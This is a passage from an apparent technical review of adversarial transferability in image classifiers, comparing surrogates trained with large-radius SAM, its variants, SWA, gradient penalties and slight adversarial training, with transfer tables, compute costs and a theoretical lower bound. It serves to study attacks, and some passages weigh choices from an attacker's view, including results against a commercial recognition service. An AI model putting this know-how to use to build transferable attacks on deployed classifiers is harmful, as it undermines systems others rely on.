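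SAM with a radius of 0.05 multiplied the ResNet-18's transfer rate by 1.4. If it did the same for the ResNet-50, the rate would rise from 17.81% to about 25%, and the larger radius would account for roughly 24 of the 31 points gained. This is a rough estimate, since the factor may well be different for a deeper network, and checking it would require training the model. But a radius of 0.05 would have to help the ResNet-50 far more than the ResNet-18 to account for most of the gain, as it does on CIFAR-10.

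Part of the contrast may be due to a ceiling effect. Transfer rates on ImageNet have plenty of room to rise, but SAM with a radius of 0.05 already fools the CIFAR-10 targets more than 75% of the time, so a larger radius can add little against the easier ones.

### Differences between targets

The ImageNet average of 48.75% combines a rate of 86% against one model with a rate of 4% against another:

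| Target | Standard training | Large-radius SAM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.5% | 85.7% | 41.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.2% | 70.3% | 45.1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 24.8% | 73.3% | 48.5 |
| WideResNet-50 | 27.1% | 73.2% | 46.1 |
| VGG19 | 16.2% | 58.2% | 42.0 |
| DenseNet-201 | 16.4% | 55.6% | 39.2 |
| Inception v1 | 9.8% | 37.9% | 28.1 |
| Inception v3 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 12.5 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 1.8% | 4.0% | 2.2 |
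| Swin-S (transformer) | 3.3% | 8.2% | 4.9 |

*Transfer rates at 4/255 from ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNet, from Gubri and colleagues.*

All ten targets became easier to fool. The largest gains were against ResNeXt-50, WideResNet-50 and ResNet-152, which share the surrogate's basic design. But a target doesn't have to resemble the surrogate, since the transfer rate against VGG19, which has a quite different structure, still rose from 16.2% to 58.2%.

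Transfer rates against the two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-S, rose little. Of 1,000 adversarial images, 40 fooled ViT-B when they were made with the large-radius surrogate, compared with 18 when they were made with the standard one. Low starting rates explain only part of this, because the rates also grew by smaller factors, 2.2 for ViT-B and 2.5 for Swin-S, compared with between 3.4 and 3.9 for Inception v1, VGG19 and DenseNet-201. A ResNet-50 surrogate with slight adversarial training reached 17.4% against ViT-B, so the ResNet-50 architecture itself is not the obstacle. The large-radius surrogate is therefore much less of a threat to vision transformers than its average transfer rate suggests.

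On CIFAR-10, unlike on ImageNet, SAM's gains in percentage points were larger for unrelated architectures than for related ones, probably because the standard surrogate already fooled the related models so often that there was little room for improvement. It fooled an independently trained ResNet-50 in 81.2% of cases, and SAM raised this to 97.3%, the smallest gain of the nine targets with published individual results. The largest gain was against Inception v3, from 49.4% to 87.3%, followed by the two VGGs, which started below 28% and ended above 60%. The VGGs remained the hardest of the nine to fool.

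### Differences between budgets

Gubri and colleagues ran the comparison at three budgets. Averaging their results over the individual targets gives these rates:

| Budget | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, large-radius SAM | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, large-radius SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 26.8% | 47.5% | 7.3% | 25.2% |
| 4/255 | 57.4% | 86.3% | 17.7% | 48.7% |
| 8/255 | 84.4% | 99.0% | 35.4% | 69.0% |

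*Averages over nine CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet targets, calculated from Gubri and colleagues' results for each target. They differ slightly from the published averages.*

On ImageNet, training the surrogate with a large radius raises transfer rates more than doubling the perturbation budget does. The large-radius surrogate at 4/255 beats the standard surrogate at 8/255 against all ten targets, by 13 points on average. At 2/255, it beats the standard surrogate at 4/255 against every target except ViT-B, where it falls short by 0.1 points. An attacker could therefore halve the maximum change to any pixel and still get higher transfer rates against nearly all targets. On CIFAR-10, the two changes raise transfer rates by about the same amount.

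Large-radius SAM has the greatest relative advantage at small perturbation budgets. It multiplies the ImageNet transfer rate by 3.4 at 2/255 and by 2.0 at 8/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the rate reaches 99%, which is too high to distinguish a good surrogate from a very good one. For the same reason, surrogates would probably differ less at 16/255, a budget many other papers use, at least against convolutional targets.

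### Accuracy as a control

A model that classifies better might also be a better surrogate, simply because good classifiers have more in common with one another. If large-radius SAM worked this way, there would be little reason to talk about its radius, and any method that raised accuracy should do. Gubri and colleagues argue against this by comparing transfer with accuracy on ordinary images:

| Surrogate | Measure | Standard training | SAM, radius 0.05 | Large-radius SAM |
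|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 94.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| | transfer rate | 56.1% | 77.3% | 85.5% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | accuracy | 69.8% | 70.3% | 67.9% |
| | transfer rate | 13.3% | 18.7% | higher (graph only) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | accuracy | 75.7% | not trained | 74.5% |
| | transfer rate | 17.8% | not trained | 48.8% |

*Test accuracy and average transfer rate at 4/255, from Gubri and colleagues.*

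Better classification can't explain why transfer improved on both datasets when the radius was raised from the usual value to the large one, because accuracy fell by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 points on ImageNet. The same argument applies to the ImageNet ResNet-50, whose accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with standard training and whose transfer rate was 31 points higher.

The argument is weaker for the step from standard training to a radius of 0.05, because accuracy and transfer at the end of training both rose. This step accounts for most of the transfer gain on CIFAR-10. Other evidence partly supports the argument here. An extra 0.8 points of accuracy seems unlikely to explain 21 points of transfer, and late in the standard surrogate's training, accuracy keeps rising while the transfer rate falls.

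The large radius lowers the surrogate's accuracy relative to standard training only on ImageNet, and this doesn't matter to an attacker who uses the surrogate only to generate adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, the second version of the paper measures accuracy on the full test set and finds the two surrogates equally accurate. In the first version, Gubri and colleagues reported that the large radius made the CIFAR-10 surrogate less accurate, but they had measured accuracy on the images they used for the attack. Those images are easy, since every target classifies them correctly, and all the surrogates scored close to 100% on them.

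### Weight decay as a control

SAM is a form of regularization, which restricts training to keep a model from fitting its training images too closely. To test whether any strong regularization would improve the surrogate, Gubri and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 surrogates with SGD and varied the weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. They tried seven values from 0.000005 to 0.005 on a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101.

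The two larger networks had the highest average transfer rate with a penalty of 0.0005, the value the targets had used, and did worse with a stronger or weaker one. The ResNet-18 did best with a weaker penalty. Gubri and colleagues suggest that a small network with more freedom can better imitate the complexity of its larger targets, but they did not test this explanation.

These results show that more regularization does not always improve transfer. They provide limited evidence about strong regularization, since only two of the seven weight decay values, 0.001 and 0.005, were stronger than the standard setting. Showing that SAM's effect is special would also require similar sweeps for other methods, such as label smoothing or data augmentation.

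The match with the targets' own value also suggests that a surrogate transfers better when its training resembles the target's. Surrogates trained with large-radius SAM transfer far better than those trained with SGD, even though their training is less similar to the targets', so SAM's benefit must outweigh the loss of similarity. An obvious follow-up would be to attack targets trained with SAM, since all the CIFAR-10 targets were trained with SGD.

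### Whether the surrogates are actually flatter

Neither control establishes that flatness causes the improvement in transfer. A surrogate trained with a large radius may not be flat over that distance, and Gubri and colleagues report Hessian measurements only for the standard surrogate. Their finding is therefore about a training method and its setting, and extending it to the flatness of the finished model is an inference.

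Recent work weakens this inference. *A Function Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) examines 240 ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. Models trained with regularization typically ended in sharper minima than those trained without it, and often performed better on measures of accuracy and safety. SAM's benefits also frequently came with increased sharpness. The paper does not test transfer attacks, and its result is in tension with the measurements by Foret and colleagues and by Deng and Pang, who both found flatter minima with SAM. Testing the inference directly would require measuring the sharpness of surrogates across the radius sweep and comparing it with their transfer rates. If sharpness fell steadily and transfer rose as the radius increased from 0.05 to 0.4, the case for flatness would be much stronger.

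### Conditions of the attack

Gubri and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so their experiments don't measure how much a large radius would help an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer.

The surrogates also learned from the same training data as the targets. Models trained on the same images probably learn many of the same accidental regularities, which an attack can exploit. Both the standard and the SAM surrogate would presumably do worse against a commercial classifier with private training data, but it is unclear whether the difference between them would also shrink.

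All the surrogates in the comparison are residual networks, and the main one is a ResNet-50. A transformer trained with a large radius might be a more natural surrogate for attacking ViT-B and Swin-S, but its best radius could be quite different, since a given distance in weight space does not have the same effect in every architecture. The targets had no special defenses, and a model trained on adversarial images would be a harder test.

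### A radius of 0.3 or 0.4

Anyone repeating the experiment will find two different radii for l-SAM. In the main text of the second version, Gubri and colleagues write that 0.3 was the best radius for SAM and define l-SAM by that value, but they give 0.4 in both the appendix on experimental settings and the table of hyperparameters.

In the first version, Gubri and colleagues use a radius of 0.4 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and call the method RFN, for "representation from flat neighborhood". The second version repeats the RFN results for individual targets exactly, under the name l-SAM, so those results must have been obtained with a radius of 0.4. On ImageNet they average 48.69%, so close to the published 48.75% that both probably come from the same surrogate. The CIFAR-10 average of 85.50% comes from newly trained surrogates and could have been obtained with either radius.

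Trained weights would let others check the transfer rates, although they would not show which radius was used. The paper directs readers to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The page there, *rfn-flatness-transferability* by the user mgubri, contained a 25-byte README and a small configuration file but no weights almost two years after its only upload.

The discrepancy hardly affects the finding. In the sweep, transfer rates at radii of 0.3 and 0.4 differ by 0.03 points on the validation targets and by half a point on the test targets, well within the noise. With a slightly different tuning run, 0.3 or 0.5 would have scored best.

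The two versions also contradict each other on batch size, which could matter more. The first lists 256 for CIFAR-10 and 128 for ImageNet, and the second lists the reverse. Since the ImageNet results for individual targets are the same in both, one of the two tables must be wrong. By Deng and Pang's formula, halving the batch size tightens the limit on curvature as much as doubling the radius, which is a bigger change than raising the radius from 0.3 to 0.4.

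## Other optimizers that seek flat minima

Gubri and colleagues trained surrogates with seven optimizers that lower sharpness: stochastic weight averaging (SWA), SAM and five variants of SAM. All seven transferred better than standard training on both datasets. AGSAM, a variant that scales SAM's neighborhood to the size of the weights, had the highest average transfer rates, beating plain large-radius SAM by 4.4 points on ImageNet but only 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Slight adversarial training, which trains the surrogate on images with very small adversarial changes, is a stronger competitor, although it doesn't seek flat minima. It matches large-radius SAM's average on ImageNet and clearly beats it against the architectures least like the surrogate.

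### What each optimizer changes

SWA leaves the training step alone. It saves the weights at $K$ points late in an ordinary run and uses their average as the final model:

$$w_{\mathrm{SWA}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k.$$

If the weights jump between the two walls of a valley of the loss during training, their average lies near the bottom. Gubri and colleagues averaged the weights from the last quarter of the epochs of their standard run. They then ran training images through the averaged network to recompute its batch-normalization statistics, which adds almost no computation.

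Adaptive SAM (ASAM) changes the uphill step. SAM limits the length of the perturbation $v$, whereas ASAM first divides each component of $v$ by the size of the corresponding weight, so a large weight may move further than a small one. The step becomes

$$\hat v = \rho\,\frac{T_w^2\,g}{\|T_w\,g\|_2},$$

where $T_w$ is, in the simplest case, a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. The neighborhood now rescales along with the weights, which fixes the problem with ReLU networks described earlier.

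ASAM's radius is relative to the size of each weight, so its values aren't comparable with SAM's. If every weight had a size of 0.1, an ASAM radius of 0.5 would give the same ball as a SAM radius of 0.05. Kwon and colleagues, who proposed ASAM, recommend multiplying SAM's radius by ten, and Gubri and colleagues found that this also worked well for transfer.

GSAM, which Zhuang and colleagues proposed, changes SAM's downhill step. SAM uses the gradient $g$ at the original weights $w$ only to find the uphill direction. GSAM also takes the component $g_\perp$ of $g$ that is perpendicular to the gradient $g'$ at $w+\hat v$, and descends along $g' - \alpha g_\perp$. The extra term slightly raises the loss at $w$ without changing, to first order, the loss at $w+\hat v$. This shrinks the gap between the two losses, which is SAM's estimate of the sharpness. Gubri and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.15.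 AGSAM combines GSAM's downhill step with ASAM's uphill step. WASAM trains with SAM and then averages the weights as SWA does.

LookSAM reduces SAM's computation. As Gubri and colleagues describe it, it computes a new uphill perturbation only at every fifth step and reuses it in between. It was unstable early in training, so they ran full SAM for the first three epochs. One extra gradient every five steps adds 20% to SGD's computation, and the three epochs of full SAM raise the overhead to 22% on CIFAR-10 and 23% on ImageNet.

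Zhang and colleagues tested an explicit penalty on the weight gradient, which has no uphill step. It adds the squared length of the gradient to the loss:

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\nabla L(w)\|_2^2.$$

The gradient of this sum is $g + \lambda Hg$, while SAM's update is about $g + \rho Hg/\|g\|_2$. So to first order, the penalty is equivalent to SAM with a radius of $\lambda\|g\|_2$, which shrinks along with the gradient. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and a gradient of length 0.1, the radius is 0.005, a tenth of SAM's usual value.

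### Which basin each optimizer reaches

SWA generally stays in the basin that SGD reached. Averaging works only if the loss is low between the averaged models, and an average of models from different basins would probably have a high loss. Kaddour and colleagues, whom Gubri and colleagues cite, report that SAM finds different basins from SGD. Gubri and colleagues conclude that some basins contain better surrogates than others and that minimizing sharpness explicitly reaches the better ones.

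WASAM averages weights within the basin that SAM finds. ASAM, GSAM, AGSAM and LookSAM apply SAM-like steps from the start of training, so they could also end up in different basins, but Gubri and colleagues did not test this. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the explicit penalty leads to a different basin either.

SWA's modest results only weakly support the claim that a surrogate must leave SGD's basin. By the last quarter of training, the learning rate had fallen from 0.1 to 0.001, so the averaged weights were probably close together. The original SWA recipe keeps the learning rate high or cycles it, which spreads the averaged weights out.

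Gubri and colleagues' results for individual targets include LGV-SWA, a surrogate that comes closer to this recipe. It averages weights collected while a finished model trains for a few more epochs at a high learning rate. Its mean transfer rate over the ten ImageNet targets is 38.7%, compared with 20.8% for their SWA surrogate. The difference is about two-thirds of the gain from large-radius SAM. The high learning rate may have carried the weights out of the original basin, so this result doesn't show that the basin contained a better surrogate.

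### Transfer rates and training costs

The costs below count forward and backward passes during training, relative to a full run of SGD.

| Surrogate | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Cost, ImageNet | Cost, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 17.81% | 56.06% | 1 | 1 |
| Early-stopped SGD | 19.97% | 70.16% | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| SWA | 20.83% | 60.26% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Large-radius LookSAM | 34.92% | 77.49% | 1.23 | 1.22 |
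| Large-radius SAM | 48.75% | 85.50% | 2 | 2 |
| Large-radius AGSAM | 53.14% | 85.72% | 2 | 2 |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.74% | 62.45% | 4 | 8 |

*Average transfer rates at 4/255 from ResNet-50 surrogates and relative training costs, from Gubri and colleagues.*

Early stopping works well on CIFAR-10 and takes little compute, adding 14 points compared with four for SWA. On ImageNet, each method adds only two or three points. SAM and its variants beat both methods on both datasets, even at the usual radius.

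AGSAM's lead on ImageNet is promising but uncertain, since each ImageNet rate seems to come from a single trained surrogate. Gubri and colleagues also don't report AGSAM's results on individual targets, so its extra 4.4 points could come from the models related to ResNet, the less similar models, or both.

LookSAM achieves 55% of large-radius SAM's gain on ImageNet and 73% on CIFAR-10 with less than a quarter of the extra computation. For an attacker with a fixed amount of computation, it may offer the best trade-off in the table between gain and computation. Gubri and colleagues did not test the other shortcut described earlier, which computes the uphill step on only part of each batch.

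Early stopping takes 0.36 times the compute of a standard run if the attacker already knows when to stop. To find the best epoch, Gubri and colleagues crafted 1,000 images after every epoch and tried them on validation models. At 50 attack steps per image, each test takes 50,000 forward and backward passes, as many as an epoch of CIFAR-10 training. Testing after all 150 epochs brings the total to about twice the compute of a standard run, the same as SAM. An attacker who already knows that transfer peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate can skip the search. On ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images, each test adds 4% to the compute for an epoch. SAM's figure also leaves out the compute for training surrogates to choose the radius.

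### The variants' radii

| Optimizer | Original radius | Large radius | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.05 | 0.4 (0.3 in the main text) | 8 (6) times |
| GSAM | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4 times |
| LookSAM | 0.05 | 0.3 | 6 times |
| ASAM | 0.5 | 3 | 6 times |
| AGSAM | 0.5 | 4 | 8 times |

*Radii used by Gubri and colleagues, who tuned the large values for transfer on CIFAR-10.*

The best radius rose for every variant, so the effect of a large radius is unlikely to be specific to plain SAM. But LookSAM gained very little from the increase. Gubri and colleagues suggest that a large radius needs a more refined update than LookSAM provides.

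A more specific reason may be that, in four steps out of five, LookSAM combines a perturbation from an earlier batch with the gradient of a new one. SAM's gain in accuracy depends on computing the perturbation and the gradient from the same batch. If its gain in transfer does too, a longer perturbation from an old batch would not help much. Testing LookSAM with a new perturbation every second step, and then every third, would show whether the benefit of a large radius returns.

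The adaptive variants also complicate the argument that a large radius improves transfer but not accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ASAM's accuracy rose from 95.1% to 95.6% with the larger radius and AGSAM's from 95.3% to 95.9%, while SAM's and GSAM's each fell by 0.7 points. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The argument holds better on ImageNet, where Gubri and colleagues compared the two radii on a ResNet-18 and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.4 points for all four optimizers.

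### Results with an explicit gradient penalty

Zhang and colleagues compared the explicit penalty with SAM and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch as the surrogate for CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for ImageNette.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNette, 4/255 | ImageNette, 8/255 | ImageNette, 16/255 |
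|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 55.2% | 81.1% | 11.3% | 27.1% | 59.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 58.6% | 90.5% | 13.2% | 31.4% | 65.4% |
| SAM | 75.9% | 97.1% | 19.5% | 52.1% | 86.2% |
| Adversarial training | 57.0% | 86.9% | 16.6% | 58.1% | 97.1% |

*Untargeted transfer rates averaged over four targets per dataset, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results.*

The penalty improves on standard training in every column, but by much less than SAM does. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, it adds three points on average, compared with 21 for SAM. It is also less reliable. Against DenseNet-121, its transfer rate was 62.8%, below the 70.7% of standard training, with an error bar of almost 11 points across three training runs. Zhang and colleagues call it the worst of the four gradient regularizers they tested, which is true of the averages at 4/255 and 8/255 but not of every target.

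The shrinking equivalent radius may explain why SAM and the penalty differ so much even though both shorten the weight gradient. If so, a stronger penalty should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's best multiplier for SAM without the division by $\|g\|_2$ was 0.3, three times the strongest penalty that Zhang and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. But a penalty strength of 0.05 already lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.4% to 92.8%, so there may be little room to increase it. The two methods also agree only to first order, so higher-order terms may contribute to the difference.

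On ImageNette, Zhang and colleagues compared the methods using the smallest penalty they tried, 0.05, and the smallest SAM radius, 0.2. They also trained models with penalties up to 1 and radii up to 3, all of which kept an accuracy above 90%. They don't report transfer rates for these models, so either method might do better than its result in the table. The ImageNette results do show that SAM can improve a surrogate that starts from trained weights, which makes SAM more practical for an attacker who has downloaded a model.

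### Slight adversarial training as a rival

Adversarial training perturbs each training image to raise the loss, then trains the network on the result. It is usually meant to make a classifier harder to fool. Springer and colleagues found that training with very small perturbations makes the classifier a better surrogate. On ImageNet, their perturbations had a length of at most 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. An attack that changes every value by 4/255 has a length of about 6.1, about 60 times as long.

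Each training step needs one gradient per attack step and one for the weights. With three attack steps on ImageNet and seven on CIFAR-10, this gives the values of 4 and 8 in the first table. This computation matters less to someone who can download the trained model, as Gubri and colleagues did for ImageNet.

Large-radius SAM and slight adversarial training have almost the same average on ImageNet, but they succeed against different targets:

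| Target | Large-radius SAM | Slight adversarial training | SAM's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 76.3% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 70.3% | 62.5% | 7.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 73.3% | 66.8% | 6.5 |
| WideResNet-50 | 73.2% | 63.4% | 9.8 |
| VGG19 | 58.2% | 48.1% | 10.1 |
| DenseNet-201 | 55.6% | 59.0% | −3.4 |
| Inception v1 | 37.9% | 47.9% | −10.0 |
| Inception v3 | 20.5% | 40.8% | −20.3 |
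| ViT-B (transformer) | 4.0% | 17.4% | −13.4 |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 8.2% | 16.8% | −8.6 |

*Transfer rates at 4/255 from ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNet, from Gubri and colleagues.*

The averages nearly tie because of which targets Gubri and colleagues chose. Large-radius SAM averages 72% over the first five targets and slight adversarial training 63%, but over the last five they average 25% and 36%. A test set with fewer ResNets would have favored slight adversarial training.

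The perturbation budget also affects which method wins:

| Budget | ImageNet, SAM | ImageNet, adversarial | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-10, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 25.2% | 17.9% | 47.5% | 19.8% |
| 4/255 | 48.7% | 49.9% | 86.3% | 63.7% |
| 8/255 | 69.0% | 76.6% | 99.0% | 95.2% |

*Large-radius SAM and slight adversarial training, averaged over ten ImageNet and nine CIFAR-10 targets, calculated from Gubri and colleagues' results for each target.*

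On ImageNet, SAM is better at 2/255 and slight adversarial training is better at 8/255. The gap is widest against ViT-B, where SAM's rate at 8/255 is 9.1% and slight adversarial training's is 38.5%. On CIFAR-10, SAM is better at every budget, and at 2/255 slight adversarial training does worse than standard training, which averages 26.8%.

Zhang and colleagues' ImageNette results follow the same pattern. SAM has the higher average at 4/255, but adversarial training does at 8/255 and 16/255. The results also vary by target architecture in a similar way. At 8/255, SAM still leads against VGG16 and DenseNet-121, but adversarial training leads by 17 points against MobileNetV2 and by 18 against Xception. On Alibaba's commercial image-recognition service, adversarial images from the two surrogates had nearly equal success rates at 8/255, 36.2% for SAM and 35.0% for adversarial training. At 16/255,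 the rates were 68.2% and 82.6%. Since these surrogates came from different training runs and a different research group, the reversal is unlikely to be caused by the particular weights that Gubri and colleagues downloaded.

### What the rivalry implies for distant architectures

Attacks from a surrogate given slight adversarial training fool ViT-B four times as often as attacks from a large-radius SAM surrogate, and a difference in weight-space flatness may not explain the gap. Gubri and colleagues cite work by Stutz and colleagues showing that adversarially trained models are also flatter than ordinary ones. If only flatness mattered, the flatter of the two surrogates should do better against every target, but each does better against half of them.

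Large-radius SAM may remove peculiarities of a single trained network but keep patterns that networks of similar design share. Adversarial training works directly on the image and may leave the surrogate relying on patterns that very different architectures also use. Neither study tested this explanation. The VGG19 result doesn't fit it well, because SAM leads there by ten points even though VGG19 has no residual connections.

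The CIFAR-10 results don't fit it either. There, large-radius SAM beats slight adversarial training against all nine targets with individual results, including Inception v3, by 87.3% to 57.9%. None of the nine is a transformer. The tuning was also unequal, because Gubri and colleagues chose SAM's radius on their own validation models but took the adversarial training budget from Springer and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues found that the best budget varies with the dataset and the strength of the attack. Retuning the budget might narrow the gap on CIFAR-10 and widen SAM's deficit on ImageNet.

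SAM can improve transfer between very different architectures when the surrogate is a transformer. With perturbations of up to 16/255, adversarial images from a standard ViT-B/16 fooled DenseNet-121 37.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for images from a ViT-B/16 trained with SAM. Zhang and colleagues took both models from a public library, and the models differ in more than the optimizer. The standard one was pretrained on a larger dataset and then trained on heavily augmented images, while the SAM version was trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues argue that heavy augmentation itself harms transfer, so SAM may not account for the whole difference.

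### Later work

The optimizers in this comparison date from 2018 to 2022, and the transfer results from 2023. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) measures how transferability varies among individual adversarial samples. The share of highly non-transferable samples fell sharply after SAM training. This is consistent with the higher average transfer rates, and it suggests that SAM removes many of the failures that come from exploiting one model's peculiarities.

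*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) compares attack algorithms, although its title suggests a new way to train surrogates. Its method, DRAP, reached 80.0% against VGG-16 and 90.7% against DenseNet-201, compared with 29.0% and 28.4% for RAP, the attack that seeks flat regions of image space. These figures can't be ranked against those for SAM and its variants, because those experiments keep the attack fixed and change only the surrogate's training.

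Deng and Pang's 2026 variant would be worth adding to Gubri and colleagues' comparison. Its radius often reached 0.3 only late in training, so testing it could show whether a surrogate needs the large radius from the first epoch or only near the end.

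## Input smoothness and gradient similarity to the target

Large-radius SAM and slight adversarial training both produce good surrogates, but they do best against different targets, so one property probably can't explain both. Zhang and colleagues proposed two properties, smoothness (how little the surrogate's gradient changes when the image changes) and similarity (how closely that gradient lines up with the target's). In their 2023 experiments, SAM made the surrogate only modestly smoother but brought its gradients closer to those of other models. Directly penalizing the model's sensitivity to the image smoothed it far more. SAM combined with one of these penalties did best on CIFAR-10. Against a ResNet-50 at 4/255, the transfer rate was 54.3% with standard training, 76.1% with SAM and 83.1% with the combination.

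### Defining the two properties

Let $\ell_F(x,y)$ be the surrogate's loss on an image $x$ with label $y$, and $\ell_G(x,y)$ the target's. Zhang and colleagues measure input smoothness by the average curvature of the loss in image space:

$$\sigma_F = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\sigma\big(\nabla_x^2\,\ell_F(x,y)\big)\big],$$

where $\nabla_x^2\,\ell_F$ is the Hessian with respect to the pixel values and $\sigma(\cdot)$ is its dominant eigenvalue. A smaller $\sigma_F$ means a smoother model. If the image moves a short distance $d$, the gradient changes by at most about $d$ times the eigenvalue, so on a smooth surrogate the gradient at the original image remains a good guide for longer.

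The formula resembles the earlier measure of sharpness, with pixels in place of weights, but it treats sign differently. Zhang and colleagues take the eigenvalue of largest magnitude and report its absolute value, according to the README in Ecosyste.ms' *TransferAttackSurrogates*, a public listing of their code. A direction in which the loss curves steeply downward therefore counts against smoothness as much as one in which it curves equally steeply upward.

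Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients on the same image:

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\|_2\,\|\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)\|_2}.$$

The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Between a ResNet-18 and a VGG16, both with standard training on CIFAR-10, it averaged 0.141, an angle of about 82 degrees. This is low but far above chance, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

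An attacker can compute smoothness from the surrogate alone. Similarity also requires the target's gradients, which the attacker doesn't have.

### A lower bound on transfer

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved a lower bound on the probability that an adversarial image transfers. They measured smoothness by the fastest change of the gradient anywhere in image space. Zhang and colleagues replaced this with the largest Hessian eigenvalue found on the data, which is never larger, and worked out the bound for untargeted attacks. The proof goes roughly as follows:

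1. Suppose a perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$ fools the surrogate. Curvature may have contributed to the rise in loss, and movement along the surrogate's gradient must have supplied the rest. Let $c_F$ be the distance along the gradient that this requires at the very least, over all images. On a smoother surrogate, curvature can contribute less, so $c_F$ is larger.
2. Let $c_G$ be a distance along the target's gradient that is certain to fool the target on every image, even if curvature works against the attack.
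3. Two arrows of length 1, one along each gradient, have their tips $\sqrt{2-2S}$ apart. A perturbation that moves $c_F$ along the surrogate's gradient therefore moves at least $c_F - \epsilon\sqrt{2-2S}$ along the target's.

Allowing for errors and failed attacks gives

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha) - (\gamma_F+\gamma_G) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha) - c_F(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon - c_G} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon - c_G}\sqrt{2-2S}.$$

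Here $1-\alpha$ is the probability that the attack fools the surrogate, $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_G$ are the two models' error rates on unaltered images, and $S$ is the lowest cosine on any image. The bound rises when the attack works better on the surrogate, when either model is more accurate, when the surrogate is smoother, and when the gradients are more alike.

This form follows from Zhang and colleagues' proof, in which they corrected an earlier error. It matches Yang and colleagues' bound for targeted attacks, except that $c_F$ and $c_G$ have the opposite signs because a targeted attack lowers a loss instead of raising one. A statement of the theorem without $c_F$ is incomplete because the surrogate's smoothness enters the bound only through that term.

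### What the bound guarantees

At the similarities that Zhang and colleagues measured, the bound guarantees nothing. Take the most favorable case, in which both models classify every original image correctly and the attack always fools the surrogate. The value of $c_F$ can't exceed $\epsilon$, because a perturbation can't move further than its own length. The value of $c_G$ is positive as soon as the target classifies a single image with a loss near zero. Setting $c_F=\epsilon$ and $c_G=0$ leaves

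$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge 1-\sqrt{2-2S},$$

which is positive only for a cosine above 0.5. For a cosine of 0.141 the root is 1.31, so the guaranteed probability is at least −0.31, which is true of any probability. The actual transfer rate between these two architectures at 4/255 was 42.3%. The bound also uses the lowest cosine on any image, which must be below the average of 0.141.

More similar gradients would not be enough to make the bound positive. If the surrogate and the target were the same network, every cosine would be 1 and every successful adversarial image would transfer. The bound would still be zero or negative, because $c_F$, a minimum over all images, can't be larger than $c_G$, a maximum. The bound can suggest which properties to measure and in which direction they might act, but only experiments can show whether they matter.

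Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that gradient similarity at the original image is not enough to determine transfer. They wanted an ensemble whose members don't share adversarial examples, which is the opposite of what a good surrogate provides. Training CIFAR-10 models to have dissimilar gradients left the ensemble with 0.0% accuracy under a 50-step BIM attack at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. When they also smoothed the models by penalizing large gradients in a neighborhood of each image, accuracy under the same attack was 50.6%. They explain that two models can draw nearly the same boundary between classes while their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. But smoothing also makes each individual model harder to fool, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect on transfer.

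In *TRS*, Yang and colleagues use smoothness to reduce transfer, whereas Zhang and colleagues use it to increase transfer. The two are compatible because Yang and colleagues smooth the models under attack and push those models' gradients apart, while Zhang and colleagues smooth only the surrogate, whose gradients the attacker follows.

### Why transfer rises and then falls with adversarial training

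Slight adversarial training improves a surrogate, but stronger adversarial training makes it worse again. Zhang and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff between smoothness and similarity.

The loss in adversarial training can be written as the ordinary loss plus a second term:

$$\ell(x,y) + \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta,y) - \ell(x,y)\Big].$$

The bracket has the same form as SAM's sharpness, with the image in place of the weights. If the image lies near a minimum of the loss, the bracket is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\epsilon^2$, where $\sigma$ is the dominant eigenvalue. Adversarial training therefore penalizes curvature in image space, and the penalty grows with the square of the budget.

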